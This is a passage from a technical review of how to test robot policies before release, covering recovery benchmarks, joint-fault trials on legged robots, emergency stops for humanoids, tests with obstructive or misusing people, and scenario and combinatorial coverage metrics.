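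A high score from the normal start did not predict good recovery. UnifoLM completed 98.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes but recovered in only 48.0% of trials. π0.5 completed fewer ordinary episodes (94.2%) but had the best recovery rate (64.4%). On RoboTwin, recovery rates ranged from 32.6% to 59.5%.

Policies were especially poor at recovering from their own mistakes. On RoboTwin, they recovered in 15% to 20% of trials that began from their own failed runs, while the best other policy recovered in 58% to 70% from the same states. Some of this gap is expected, because the states came from runs the original policy had failed. Even so, a gate that reuses the previous version's failures may be too easy for a candidate that fails in other ways. The developer should also collect off-course states from the candidate's own runs.

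The selection of states limits what the benchmark can show about safety. Li and colleagues removed cases with irreversible damage. They then ran 20 trials from each remaining state, five with each of four policies, and kept only states with 2 to 18 recoveries. The benchmark scores six policies on each platform, including these four, so middling recovery rates are partly a result of the selection.

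More importantly, *RoboRecover* leaves out situations in which the robot should give up. If the hand-over arm cracks a bracket or jams against the bench, it should stop and call for help. A policy that keeps trying could do well on the benchmark but be dangerous in these situations. The factory's matrix would need separate cells for unrecoverable states, in which a safe stop counts as a pass and further attempts count as a failure.

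### Faults on physical robots

In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, and had it pick up an object from the floor and place it on a table while one leg joint was faulty. One part of their controller estimates which joint has failed, and another limits how far the body leans towards the damaged leg. They ran 20 physical trials for each combination of fault and table height, which is enough to compare faults.

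| Table height | Fault | Stayed upright | Placed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | Weakened joint | 20 | 19 |
| 50 cm | Joint with no torque | 20 | 18 |
| 50 cm | Locked joint | 19 | 16 |
| 75 cm | Weakened joint | 20 | 18 |
| 75 cm | Joint with no torque | 19 | 16 |
| 75 cm | Locked joint | 17 | 14 |
| 90 cm | Weakened joint | 19 | 16 |
| 90 cm | Joint with no torque | 16 | 13 |
| 90 cm | Locked joint | 14 | 9 |

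At 90 centimetres with a locked joint, the robot failed to place the object in 11 trials, staying upright in 5 of them and falling in the other 6. Zhong and colleagues describe the 70% survival rate as strong adaptation to a fault absent from training, but someone standing beside the robot would face a fall in three attempts out of ten.

Locked joints produced the worst results at every height, so a gate that tests only weak motors could miss a serious problem. However, the location of the fault may also have affected the results. In the paper's examples, the weak motor was in a front hip, the complete loss of torque was in a front thigh and the locked joint was in a rear calf, and calf faults were also the hardest in simulation. To separate the effects of fault type and location, a developer would have to test each type of fault in the same joint.

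The physical trials did not include a controller without fault handling for comparison. In simulation, such a controller survived 29.4% of runs in which a joint had no torque, while the full system survived 80.8%.

Other physical tests are demonstrations. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) switched off both hind legs of a Go2, and it moved across flat ground on its front legs. They also sent it over rocks with one hind leg off. These tests show that such movement is possible, but a release gate has to measure how often it works.

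Unplanned faults can be more severe than injected ones. In *Around the World* (2026), a 270-gram walking robot landed and resumed walking in 24 of 30 trials in which it was dropped 20 to 30 centimetres. The six failures included motors that shut down after drawing too much current, a battery contact that came loose and a drive belt that slipped by one tooth. A policy can shift weight away from a weak leg, but it can do nothing once the battery is disconnected. Safety then depends on the hardware, such as brakes that close when power fails.

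### Testing the stop separately from the policy

A safety controller works independently of the policy to carry out the stops and force limits that robot standards require. Engineers test it separately because it has to work when the policy is wrong, and because they can calculate its failure rate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design that cuts power through two monitored switches, with a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours.

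Separate tests also show which part prevented an accident. If the safety controller stops the hand-over arm just before it reaches a worker's hand, the episode ends without injury, but the policy still made a dangerous movement. The developer should therefore test the policy in simulation with the safety controller off, test the safety controller with deliberately bad commands, and then test both together.

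This division works well for an arm bolted to a bench, provided its brakes hold it when the power goes off, but a walking humanoid falls without power. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because in machine safety a machine without power is normally assumed to be safe. A humanoid has to stay standing to stop safely, so the safety function depends on balance software whose failure rate nobody has established.

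Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid. When a light curtain detects a person, a safety-rated computer triggers a stop, and the robot receives the command to stand still wirelessly. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. These results are encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to cover every moment of a stride. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stop, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

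The response time determines how far people have to be from the robot. Ding and colleagues add up the stages from detection to standstill and get a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, using the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. Their system allows a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds and matches the slowest trial. The relevant standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the required distance grows from about 1.8 to 2.0 metres, in a workspace of only 3 by 1.5 metres. Neither distance includes an allowance for the robot's own movement.

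Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then triggered a stop in simulation from many moments of the task. The stop routine moves the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a set position, regardless of nearby objects. Stops from about 35% of the moments sampled evenly from the physical robot's runs led to a fall or collision. The risk was highest during picking and placing, and in the simulated task the usual cause was the upper body hitting something while the feet stayed still. A gate that tests the emergency stop only while the robot walks would miss most of this danger.

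Sun and colleagues trained a network to recognise these moments in advance. On five new runs of the physical robot, it identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. They argue that its accuracy of over 99% on unsafe moments, achieved with a stricter threshold, satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, an industrial grade of reliability. This claim is too strong, because the 99% comes from simulation, at a setting where the network also rejected 38% of safe moments, and because certification requires evidence about the hardware and software as well as test-set accuracy. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

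### What to record in a fault cell

As with the pass threshold, the developer has to decide before seeing the results what the robot should do for each fault. With 10% less gripping force, the hand-over arm can still deliver the bracket, so it should finish. With a locked elbow, it may be unable to reach the worker, so it should stop.

A fault cell should then record four results for each episode:

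| Result | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the robot completed the task, if completion was the expected response |
| Detection time | Time from the start of the fault to the robot's first response to it |
| Stopping distance | How far the robot moved between the start of the fault and standstill |
| Final state | Posture, contact with people or objects, what the gripper holds, and whether the robot stays still |

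Slow fault detection can add more to a robot's stopping distance than braking does. Suppose the hand-over arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and, like the wheeled robot in *ROBOVAST*, needs 5 centimetres to brake. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to detect the fault, it travels another 15 centimetres before braking, or 20 in total. If detection takes 0.05 seconds, about the time Zhong and colleagues' estimator took to identify a faulty joint, the total falls to 7.5 centimetres. A table of task failures would not show the difference between these two cases.

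The gate should check more than whether the robot has stopped, because a stopped arm may still be pressing on someone's hand or may start again when the fault clears. Ding and colleagues require a person to reset their robot before it can move, and a gate can check this by removing the fault and waiting to see whether the robot stays still. For a humanoid, the episode should continue after the robot stands still, until it has sat down or a frame supports it, so that turning off the power won't make it fall.

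## Tests with people who obstruct, mislead or misuse the robot

People can change their behaviour to make the robot fail, unlike a faulty joint. They are also harder to test with, because a developer can disable a motor on purpose but can't risk crushing a volunteer's hand to see what the robot does next.

### Unpredictable, careless and deliberate behaviour

Test suites often put all difficult human behaviour under one heading. The matrix for the factory's hand-over arm, for example, has a single row for an "adversarial human". That row covers ordinary behaviour, carelessness, deliberate physical interference and deliberate spoken interference, each of which calls for a different response from the arm.

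| Behaviour | Example at the bench | What the arm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movement | The worker turns to answer a colleague and their hand drifts away | Wait, then complete the hand-over |
| Foreseeable misuse | The worker tugs at the part before the gripper opens, to save time | Avoid jerking or pinching the hand, then continue |
| Physical interference | Someone holds the arm back or covers its camera | Stop and stay stopped |
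| Harmful or deceptive instruction | Someone tells the arm to push a part into a colleague | Refuse, and make no dangerous movement |

Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted. Whether misuse is foreseeable depends partly on what the manufacturer already knows. In Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*, Avride, which makes delivery robots, says that some people "test" a new robot by stepping in front of it, and calls this "a known and expected phase". A company that has said this would struggle to justify leaving such pedestrians out of its tests.

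The arm's sensors record movement but not intent, so a cell should specify how far, how fast and how often the person moves. Intent matters when the developer chooses those values, because recordings of normal shifts give a realistic range for ordinary movement, but deliberate interference has no natural upper limit.

### What people do to robots in public

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) analysed 12 hours of data on 522 children who came near a robot, and 40 hours that included 363 children who physically abused it (about nine an hour). They describe four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. A child was more likely to move up a stage when other children were already abusing the robot, joined in or encouraged it. These are correlations, and children inclined to hit robots may arrive together. Still, a scenario matrix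 that simulates only one child at a time would leave out the conditions in which the worst abuse occurred.

Serena Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports calmer behaviour in San José, California, where students watched small delivery robots for twelve hours. People most often took photographs. The next most common reaction was to get in the robot's way, either by accident while taking a picture or on purpose to see what it would do. A few people stepped in front of it repeatedly. Nobody vandalised the robots, and they hit no one, though there were some close calls.

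Bystanders in San José also helped the robots. In nine hours, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and people freed or righted them every time. One robot got caught in wires on an active construction site, and a worker went in to free it. A matrix should include scenarios with helpers, because someone lifting a fallen robot may have their hands beside its wheels when it restarts.

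Later news reports describe rougher treatment. Billy Penn (2026), a Philadelphia news site, reports that videos of people sitting on delivery robots, spraying graffiti on them and kicking one over appeared within three weeks of the robots' arrival. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes similar vandalism in cities across the US. Futurism's *Bot Bashing* reports that vandals in Sheffield, England, covered two robots in paint, which can block a camera's view. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, describes a retired professor who blocked a robot in a peaceful protest. News reports show what kinds of interference occur but not how often, because uneventful deliveries don't make the news.

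A protester may stay in the way much longer than a curious passer-by, and some robots behave differently after a long obstruction. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, gave a robot an "anger" value that rises by 2 points a second while someone blocks it and falls by half a point a second otherwise. The robot shows mild anger at 65 and strong anger at 95. If the value starts at zero, a child has to block the robot for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger, so a scenario with a ten-second obstruction would test neither response.

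In one set of laboratory trials with children, obstruction became less frequent only when the robot showed "furious" anger. To show fury, the robot may turn from side to side and swing an arm as if to shake the person off, so it could make its most vigorous movements when a child is close. A release gate for this robot should count any contact during these episodes, even if the child then moves away.

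### Five ways to represent a person

A scripted person follows a path the tester fixed in advance. Every candidate policy faces the same movements, which makes comparisons fair, but the scripted person doesn't react to the robot. If the arm slows down to let a hand pass, the scripted person won't use the pause to grab the part, as a real person might.

A model fitted to recordings of real people generates similar movements, so it also reproduces how those people treated the robot. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on city streets, people consistently gave way and the robots rarely moved aside for them. A model fitted to recordings from those streets would produce pedestrians who do all the avoiding, and even a robot that never avoided anyone would look safe among them. Pedestrians in the study also casually opened the lids of parked robots, which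 a model of walking paths cannot represent.

Models fitted to recordings can cover abuse if the recordings include it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes unsupervised groups of children punching, kicking and shaking a robot in an Osaka shopping mall. The researchers fitted a statistical model to when abuse occurred, and the robot used the model to predict it and move away. This reduced abuse, though Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that moving away also interrupts the robot's work.

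Developers can also train an agent to provoke failures by rewarding it each time the robot does something wrong. Such an agent can find weaknesses that scripted tests miss, but it may do so with movements no person could make, such as reversing direction instantly at full speed. Limits on speed, acceleration and reach rule out impossible movements, but they still allow ones that a person would be very unlikely to make. Before counting a failure, the developer could have someone act out the agent's movement with the robot switched off.

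A test dummy can measure the force of a blow, which a simulator can only estimate. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, lists human limits for force, pressure and energy, according to the robot safety survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But a dummy doesn't flinch, grab or pull back, and a person who pulls back a trapped hand may suffer a worse injury than one who keeps it still.

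Volunteers do react to the robot, within limits that protect them from harm. In *Behavior of a Person-Following Robot in Pedestrian Environments*, a pedestrian tried to confuse a robot that was following its operator. The pedestrian cut between them twice in one run, passing 0.38 and 0.62 metres from the robot's bumper, and in another test tried to take the operator's place. The robot kept following its operator. It slowed to about 0.1 metres per second after the pedestrian cut in, but by then the pedestrian had moved aside, so the test doesn't show that the robot would have avoided somewho stood still.

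Volunteers also know they are in a test. Researchers can observe the public instead, but they usually need ethics approval and may have to announce the study. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall* acknowledges that its public notice and the choice to opt out may have changed how some people behaved. Field studies are still valuable for finding behaviour that nobody planned to test. The review *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* gives the example of young children deliberately blocking a robot, which led to research on avoiding such encounters.

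### SASSI: searching for dangerous positions

Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, simulated a factory cell in which a worker leaves a metal assembly on a bench and an arm takes it to a spot welder and back. Walls surround the real cell. The simulation replaces them with a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters. From a safety analysis, Lesage and Alexander derived five events for the software to detect:

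- The arm exceeds the speed limit for its region.
- The arm exceeds the speed limit close to a person or object.
- A collision endangers the arm, the assembly or the worker.
- The arm moves while something obstructs the cell.
- The arm stops before it reaches its target.

They classify the first three as hazards and the other two as unsafe actions, which may lead to a hazard. The search could change only the arm's position, the worker's position and whether a speed restriction was on.

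Each event receives a score from 0 to 1 for how close it came to happening. For speeding near a person, the software scores closeness and speed at each instant, takes the lower of the two, and keeps the highest result from the whole run:

score = max over time of min(closeness, speed)

A fast arm far from anyone therefore scores 0. Hazards count ten times as much as unsafe actions, so the highest possible total is 3 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 32. Partial scores let a search move towards more dangerous cases before anything has gone wrong.

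Lesage and Alexander compared random sampling with five guided searches, at 1,000 runs each, and found that the guided searches did no better. All six methods triggered all five events, and random sampling reached the maximum of 32. Each method also covered about 55% of the possible combinations of two conditions, though some of the rest cannot occur, such as a worker standing at the bench and the welder at once. Lesage and Alexander explain that hazards were too common in this setup to show the value of a guided search.

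Only one of the six methods found any run without an event. This may be partly because the last event on the list, as worded, could include an arm that correctly halts for a person. A gate with this oracle could therefore penalise a policy for halting correctly, which the gate is supposed to require.

The runs exposed two safety problems. The arm could reach outside the cell and hit the worker, and it could hit someone at the bench even when the arm stayed inside the cell. The sensor stops the arm only when someone enters the cell, so it would not prevent either collision. In other runs, the worker collided with a motionless arm. The safety analysis had not listed an unsafe action for this because its model had no controller for the worker.

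The simulated worker stands still in every run, so SASSI can find dangerous places to stand but cannot show how the arm responds when someone reaches in, pulls away or grabs the part. The factory would need tests with moving people to cover any of its "adversarial human" cells.

### NVIDIA's warehouse scenarios

NVIDIA offers five simulated warehouse scenarios with moving people. They test an alarm rather than a robot policy, but many robots also have to detect whether someone has entered a protected zone. Cameras monitor a work zone beside a loading dock, and software controls when the alarm is muted as a forklift goes in and out of a trailer. The software must not mute the alarm while a person is in the zone. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the test tool, the simulator provides everyone's true position, so the tool can calculate the correct output 30 times a second and compare it with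 the software's actual output.

Three simulated people walk between waypoints, and only their movements differ between scenarios. The table uses the settings in NVIDIA's *Test Scenarios*.

| Scenario | Natural length | Chance that a waypoint is inside the zone | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-roi | 5 minutes | 100% | A person is always present |
| psf-edge | 5 minutes | 50% | A person is on the boundary |
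| psf-clear | 5 minutes | 50%, with a 1.5-metre band around the boundary excluded | People are clearly inside or outside |
| balanced | 10 minutes | 60% | Mixed activity |
| fast | 20 minutes | 60% | Errors that build up over time |

The boundary should have its own scenario because small errors matter most there. The software can misjudge the position of someone in the middle of the zone by half a metre and still make the right decision, but at the edge an error of a few centimetres can reverse that decision. Position estimates also fluctuate, so the alarm could switch on and off repeatedly for a person who is barely moving.

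Developers reduce this switching with hysteresis and debouncing. Hysteresis uses separate lines for entering and leaving, so a person has to step well outside before the software counts them as gone. Debouncing makes the software wait until a reading has been steady for a moment before acting on it. With too little of either, the alarm flickers and workers may learn to ignore it. If the software waits too long when someone enters, the alarm stays muted while a person is in the zone.

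NVIDIA generates psf-edge and psf-clear with the same settings except for the excluded band, so a lower score on psf-edge points to trouble at the boundary. But the psf-edge settings, which are almost the same as those for the balanced scenario, only allow waypoints near the edge and do not concentrate them there. A developer should measure how long the simulated people spend close to the boundary before counting it as tested.

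The tool splits each recording into clips. According to NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report*, a clip passes if the actual decision matches the correct one in at least 95% of frames, and fails below 80%. A one-minute clip can therefore pass even if the alarm is wrongly muted for three seconds. NVIDIA reports these dangerous errors separately and says its recommended ranges are not acceptance criteria. A company that wants a release gate therefore has to set its own limit on how long the alarm may be muted while someone is present. It also needs more than one scenario, because an alarm that is never muted would get a perfect score on the in-roi scenario.

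NVIDIA also describes a known fault in which the software's record of who is present gradually becomes inaccurate on long runs, and the alarm can be wrongly muted. The test tool restarts the software between runs to keep one scenario from affecting the next. A warehouse may run the software for a whole shift without a restart, so a gate should include at least one test of that length.

### Harmful and deceptive instructions

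People can also misuse a robot by telling it to do something dangerous. Chatbot developers try to prevent harmful responses by training models to refuse and by filtering text, but Feng and colleagues point out that neither checks whether a movement is physically safe. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action.

The matrix needs separate cells for whether the robot refuses a harmful instruction and whether it moves safely. A hand-over arm might pass the refusal test by declining to push a part into a colleague, but fail the movement test because its gripper continues an earlier movement towards the worker's hand. It should agree to a request for a screwdriver, but it could still present the blade first.

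Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, describe a case in which refusing the request would not help. Someone asks a robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing nearby. The child runs in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. They propose a requirement that limits how hard the robot may brake when it carries something hot and a collision is possible. Gentler braking needs a longer stopping distance. The wheeled robot in *ROBOVAST*, which can stop in 5 centimetres from its top speed, would need 25 if it braked a fifth as hard. The robot carrying the soup would therefore have to notice the child earlier or move more slowly from the start.

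Chen and colleagues used a language model to expand 48 starting situations, some involving children, older people or wheelchair users, into 365 hazards. The hazards are ideas for test cells, not evidence of how often robots cause such accidents. A developer still has to check that each one is physically plausible.

The rate at which a robot refuses harmful instructions is only informative alongside the rate at which it refuses harmless ones. If a robot arm refused 95 of 100 harmful instructions but also 40 of 100 harmless ones with similar wording, workers would soon look for ways around the refusals. The developer should also record what the arm did after each refusal, and test instructions that contain false information. If someone tells the arm that the bench is clear when a hand is resting on it, the arm should rely on its sensors.

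### How capable an attacker to assume

A gate that tests deliberate interference must state what the attacker can do, because someone with a crowbar or access to the control software can make almost any robot dangerous. Without that statement, a pass has no clear meaning. For the hand-over arm, the factory might assume one adult who uses bare hands or objects from the bench for up to two minutes, and who can speak to the arm but cannot open its casing or alter its software. A delivery robot needs a different assumption, such as several children who push and kick it together.

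A developer could define an attacker so weak that every candidate policy passes. Records of past incidents set a minimum for what the simulated attacker has to do. For example, after the events in Philadelphia, a delivery company could hardly justify leaving out kicking.

Blocking a release over failures in these cells makes sense when other people could get hurt. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that a robot that someone pushes hard can fall and injure people who had nothing to do with the attack. A team can also easily set aside a result that is only reported when a release is late.

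The case for reporting results without using them to block a release is strongest for attackers that adapt. A trained attacker's success depends on how long the developer trained it as well as on the robot, so a candidate could fail this year even though an equally safe one passed last year. Blocking the new candidate would keep the older policy in service, and that policy might do worse against the new attacker. Real attackers also change their methods after a release, so even a strict gate soon goes out of date.

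A developer can reconcile these arguments by blocking a release only when an attack from a fixed set, within the stated limits, causes harm, and reporting all other results. The factory would have to change its matrix, which currently requires 18 completed hand-overs out of 20 even when the worker keeps interfering, so an arm that sensibly gives up fails. In cells for persistent interference, the factory should still block a release for any collision but only report task completion. If a trained attacker then finds a new way to cause a collision using movements a person could make, the safety engineer can add that attack to the fixed set for the next release and also run the current policy against it.

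## How coverage is measured and whether it finds faults

A safety engineer can enlarge the matrix by adding attacks, but it may still leave out most of what a robot will meet. Developers report its coverage, which is the share of a defined set of situations, or of combinations of factors, that the tests include. Coverage doesn't depend on the results, so a robot that fails every test has the same coverage as one that passes them all. High coverage is therefore a reason to trust a pass only if it makes the tests more likely to find faults. The few experiments on this question have found that choosing tests for coverage has little or no advantage over choosing them at random.

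### Why someone has to choose the total

Developers measure coverage by drawing up a finite list of situations and calculating what percentage of it they have tested. The list has to be finite because a percentage can't be calculated from the infinitely many situations a robot can meet. A worker's hand, for instance, can enter the arm's path at any height, angle and speed. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, call the number of possible test inputs "effectively infinite".

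Alexander and colleagues argue that a tester must be able to calculate the coverage percentage and, in practice, reach 100%. No one can calculate the percentage of a robot's faults that tests have found, because no one knows how many faults there are. A tester could calculate the percentage of a simulator's possible road maps that have been tested, but would never get close to 100%.

Coverage can change greatly depending on which values are listed for each parameter. In the ROBOVAST tests of a wheeled robot, Pasch and colleagues used four levels of laser noise and four levels of missing data, each from 0 to 0.15 in steps of 0.05. They ran all 16 combinations, so coverage was 100%. With steps of 0.01, there would be 16 levels of each and 256 combinations, and the same 16 tests would cover about 6% of them.

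### Scenario coverage and the ROBOVAST campaign

Pasch and colleagues define coverage as the share of valid scenarios that the tester has run:

coverage = (concrete scenarios run ÷ all valid concrete scenarios) × 100%

A scenario is valid if its parts are compatible. For example, the robot must be able to reach its goal around the obstacles. Pasch and colleagues publish no coverage percentage for their own campaign, and any percentage would depend on how finely they divided each range.

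The campaign's 5,480 configurations were spread over five indoor maps. One map came from a real university building, and two were designed to be difficult. The runs totalled more than 1,800 hours and 1,873 kilometres of simulated driving. A cluster of up to 1,920 processors completed them in about seven hours.

| Test set | Configurations | A run fails if | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,872 | The robot comes too close to an obstacle | 61.24% |
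| Robustness | 1,792 | The errors in its estimated position add up to more than 0.3 metres | 82.80% |
| Performance | 1,816 | Its path strays too far from the planned one | 98.12% |

These success rates leave out many runs. With 20 runs per configuration, there should be 109,600 runs, but the published successes and failures add up to 89,739. Pasch and colleagues exclude runs in which the robot failed to start, because the navigation software did not cause those failures, and this presumably explains most of the gap. In the safety set, the gap is 31% of the planned runs. A coverage figure based on the list of configurations would count a configuration even if few of its runs had produced a result.

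The pass rules also affect the success rates. The performance rule permits a deviation equal to the planned path's length multiplied by the robot's radius in its navigation settings. If the radius is the default 0.22 metres, a robot on a 20-metre route could typically be 4 metres off course and still pass. The safety rule is strict in places because it measures an obstacle's size from its centre to its corner. Most obstacles were boxes 0.8 metres wide, and a robot passing the middle of a box's side needed about 22 centimetres of clearance, although it could stop in 5 centimetres. Some safety failures may therefore have involved little danger.

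Nearly all the safety failures were repeatable, and the repeatable ones came from layouts with many obstacles or with an obstacle that appeared just ahead of the robot. Across the whole campaign, failures clustered at corners, in doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors. A tester could therefore raise coverage by adding hundreds of straight corridors but find almost no new failures.

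### Tag-based coverage

A developer can also measure how well a collection of recorded scenarios represents the ODD, before choosing any tests from it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, do this with categories and tags. A category is a type of scenario, such as another car cutting in. A tag marks a relevant detail, such as a vehicle on the left. The developer also chooses n, the number of examples required for each pairing of a tag with a category:

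coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all pairings ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of recorded scenarios in a pairing. Suppose the factory has recorded its hand-over arm at work and wants two examples of each pairing.

| | Dim light | Forearm in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a bracket | 3 | 0 |
| Taking back a part | 1 | 5 |

The formula caps each count at 2, so the sum is 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5. The maximum is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. Because of the cap, the five recordings of a forearm during a return can't make up for the missing recordings of a forearm during a hand-over. But the formula doesn't account for whether two tags occur together, so the factory could reach 100% without a single recording of a forearm in dim light.

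De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. With 10 categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% even when they required ten examples of each pairing. The tags describe only the type, position or movement of vehicles, so the result doesn't show that the recordings cover rain or darkness.

They also propose three measures of whether the categories capture what is in the recordings:

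- **Time:** the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- **Actors:** the share of relevant vehicles or people that appear in at least one scenario.
- **Actors over time:** for each relevant vehicle or person, the share of its time nearby that belongs to a scenario involving it, averaged over all of them.

The last measure can show gaps that the actor count misses. Suppose one worker spends 10 seconds near the arm, all of it within recorded scenarios, and another spends 20 seconds there, only 5 of them within scenarios. Both workers appear in a scenario, so actor coverage is 100%. Coverage over time is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. The developer can then look at what the second worker was doing in the other 15 seconds.

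On the motorway data, about 75% of moments belonged to at least one of the ten categories. The rest contained no vehicle that matched any of them, and adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. The measure was useful here because it helped identify a missing category, but a developer can also reach 100% by adding a broad category without collecting new data.

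### Combinations of factors

Testing each factor on its own can miss a failure that needs two of them, such as a weak gripper and a worker who pulls. Suppose a developer has five factors with three values each. There are 3⁵ = 243 full combinations, but far fewer pairs of values. Two factors can be chosen from five in 10 ways, and each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs in all. In general, with k factors of v values each:

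t-way coverage = distinct combinations of t values in the tests ÷ (C(k, t) × vᵗ)

C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. One test of all five factors includes 10 pairs, so a small set of tests, called a covering array, can include all 90. The tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) show that 11 tests are enough for five factors and that six factors require 12.

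A smaller case shows how this works. The factory tests the arm in normal or dim light, with a strong or weak gripper, and with a worker who stays still or pulls. There are eight full combinations, but four tests include every pair:

| Test | Light | Gripper | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Strong | Still |
| 2 | Normal | Weak | Pulls |
| 3 | Dim | Strong | Pulls |
| 4 | Dim | Weak | Still |

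These four tests have 100% pair coverage, but none combines dim light, a weak gripper and a pulling worker. If the arm drops the part only when all three are present, the tests will miss it. Likewise, the 11 tests of five factors include all 90 pairs but only 11 of the 243 full combinations, or 4.5%. *ROBOGATE* spread its sampled values evenly, which doesn't guarantee that every pair will appear.

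Covering larger combinations takes many more tests. For eight factors with three values each, Colbourn and colleagues found sets of these sizes:

| Combinations included | Tests |
|---|---|
| All groups of three values | 42 |
| All groups of four values | 141 |
| All groups of six values | 1,152 |
| Every full combination | 6,561 |

At 20 episodes per test, covering every group of six would take 23,040 episodes. That is practical in simulation but hardly practical on a physical arm.

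### How many factors a failure involves

How many factors to test in combination depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied this for ordinary software since the late 1990s. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer need three or more. One of its two-factor examples is a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, write that no one has reported a failure that needed more than six.

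If no failure depends on more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in a sense as good as testing everything. NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive", though it adds that no method is guaranteed to find every defect. A NIST summary of six studies describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". Whether tests find a fault also depends on the values chosen for each factor. If the arm fails only when a third of the part is hidden, tests at a quarter and a half won't reveal the failure, however many combinations they include.

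This evidence comes from conventional software, and there are good reasons to doubt that it carries over to learned policies. Kacker and Kuhn explain the pattern by pointing out that most of the conditions at which a program branches, such as "if the altitude is zero", involve only one or two variables, so most faults do too. A neural network has no such list of conditions. When its input is an image, a change in the light alters thousands of pixel values at once and also changes the effect of everything else in the scene.

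Failures of learned policies are also often intermittent. A software fault of the kind NIST describes appears every time the values that trigger it occur together, so one test of each combination is enough to find it. But if a combination causes an arm to drop the part in one episode out of ten, a single test of that combination will usually miss the problem.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, moving the camera alone made some policies fail most of their attempts, so testing one factor at a time does find many failures. But changing two factors together caused more failures than the single changes predicted. Testing all pairs is therefore a sensible minimum for a release matrix, but no one has shown that covering all pairs, or even all groups of six, is enough for a learned policy. The evidence for such tests applies more directly to the conventional software around the policy, such as the code that converts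 its outputs into motor commands.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that testers of self-driving cars usually measure coverage for single factors, or at most for two or three together. A fixed list of factors also suits traffic badly, because the number of vehicles varies from scene to scene. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead draw each scene as a network whose lines show which vehicles follow, drive beside or approach one another. They then calculate how many of the vehicles belong to known patterns, such as a car following another while a third drives alongside. A similar network could describe several workers moving around a robot.

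### Situation coverage

Programmers have long measured coverage by the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, which typically performs the same calculations on every image, so a single episode can execute almost all of its code. Line coverage also misses situations that the programmers forgot. Alexander and colleagues give the example of software that distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads. Tests of all three would execute every part of the program without revealing that it has no code for handling snow.

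They therefore proposed situation coverage, which measures the share of possible situations outside the robot that the tests include. In their example, a self-driving car meets junctions where roads can leave in four directions. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, and at least one must, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes. The car must also deal with four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If the tests only have to include each shape and each kind of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If they have to include every kind at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60.

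Large-scale situation coverage counts what is present in a test, so a map with a lorry and a crossroads covers both, even if the car never meets the lorry there. Small-scale coverage counts what happens during the run, so the car has to meet the lorry at the crossroads. Large-scale coverage is easy to calculate in advance but can be misleading. In the factory's matrix, a worker might reach into the arm's path while the arm is waiting at the far end of the bench. A large-scale rule would count the episode towards the cell, although the arm never had to react. A small-scale rule would count it only if the hand came within, say, 30 centimetres of the moving arm.

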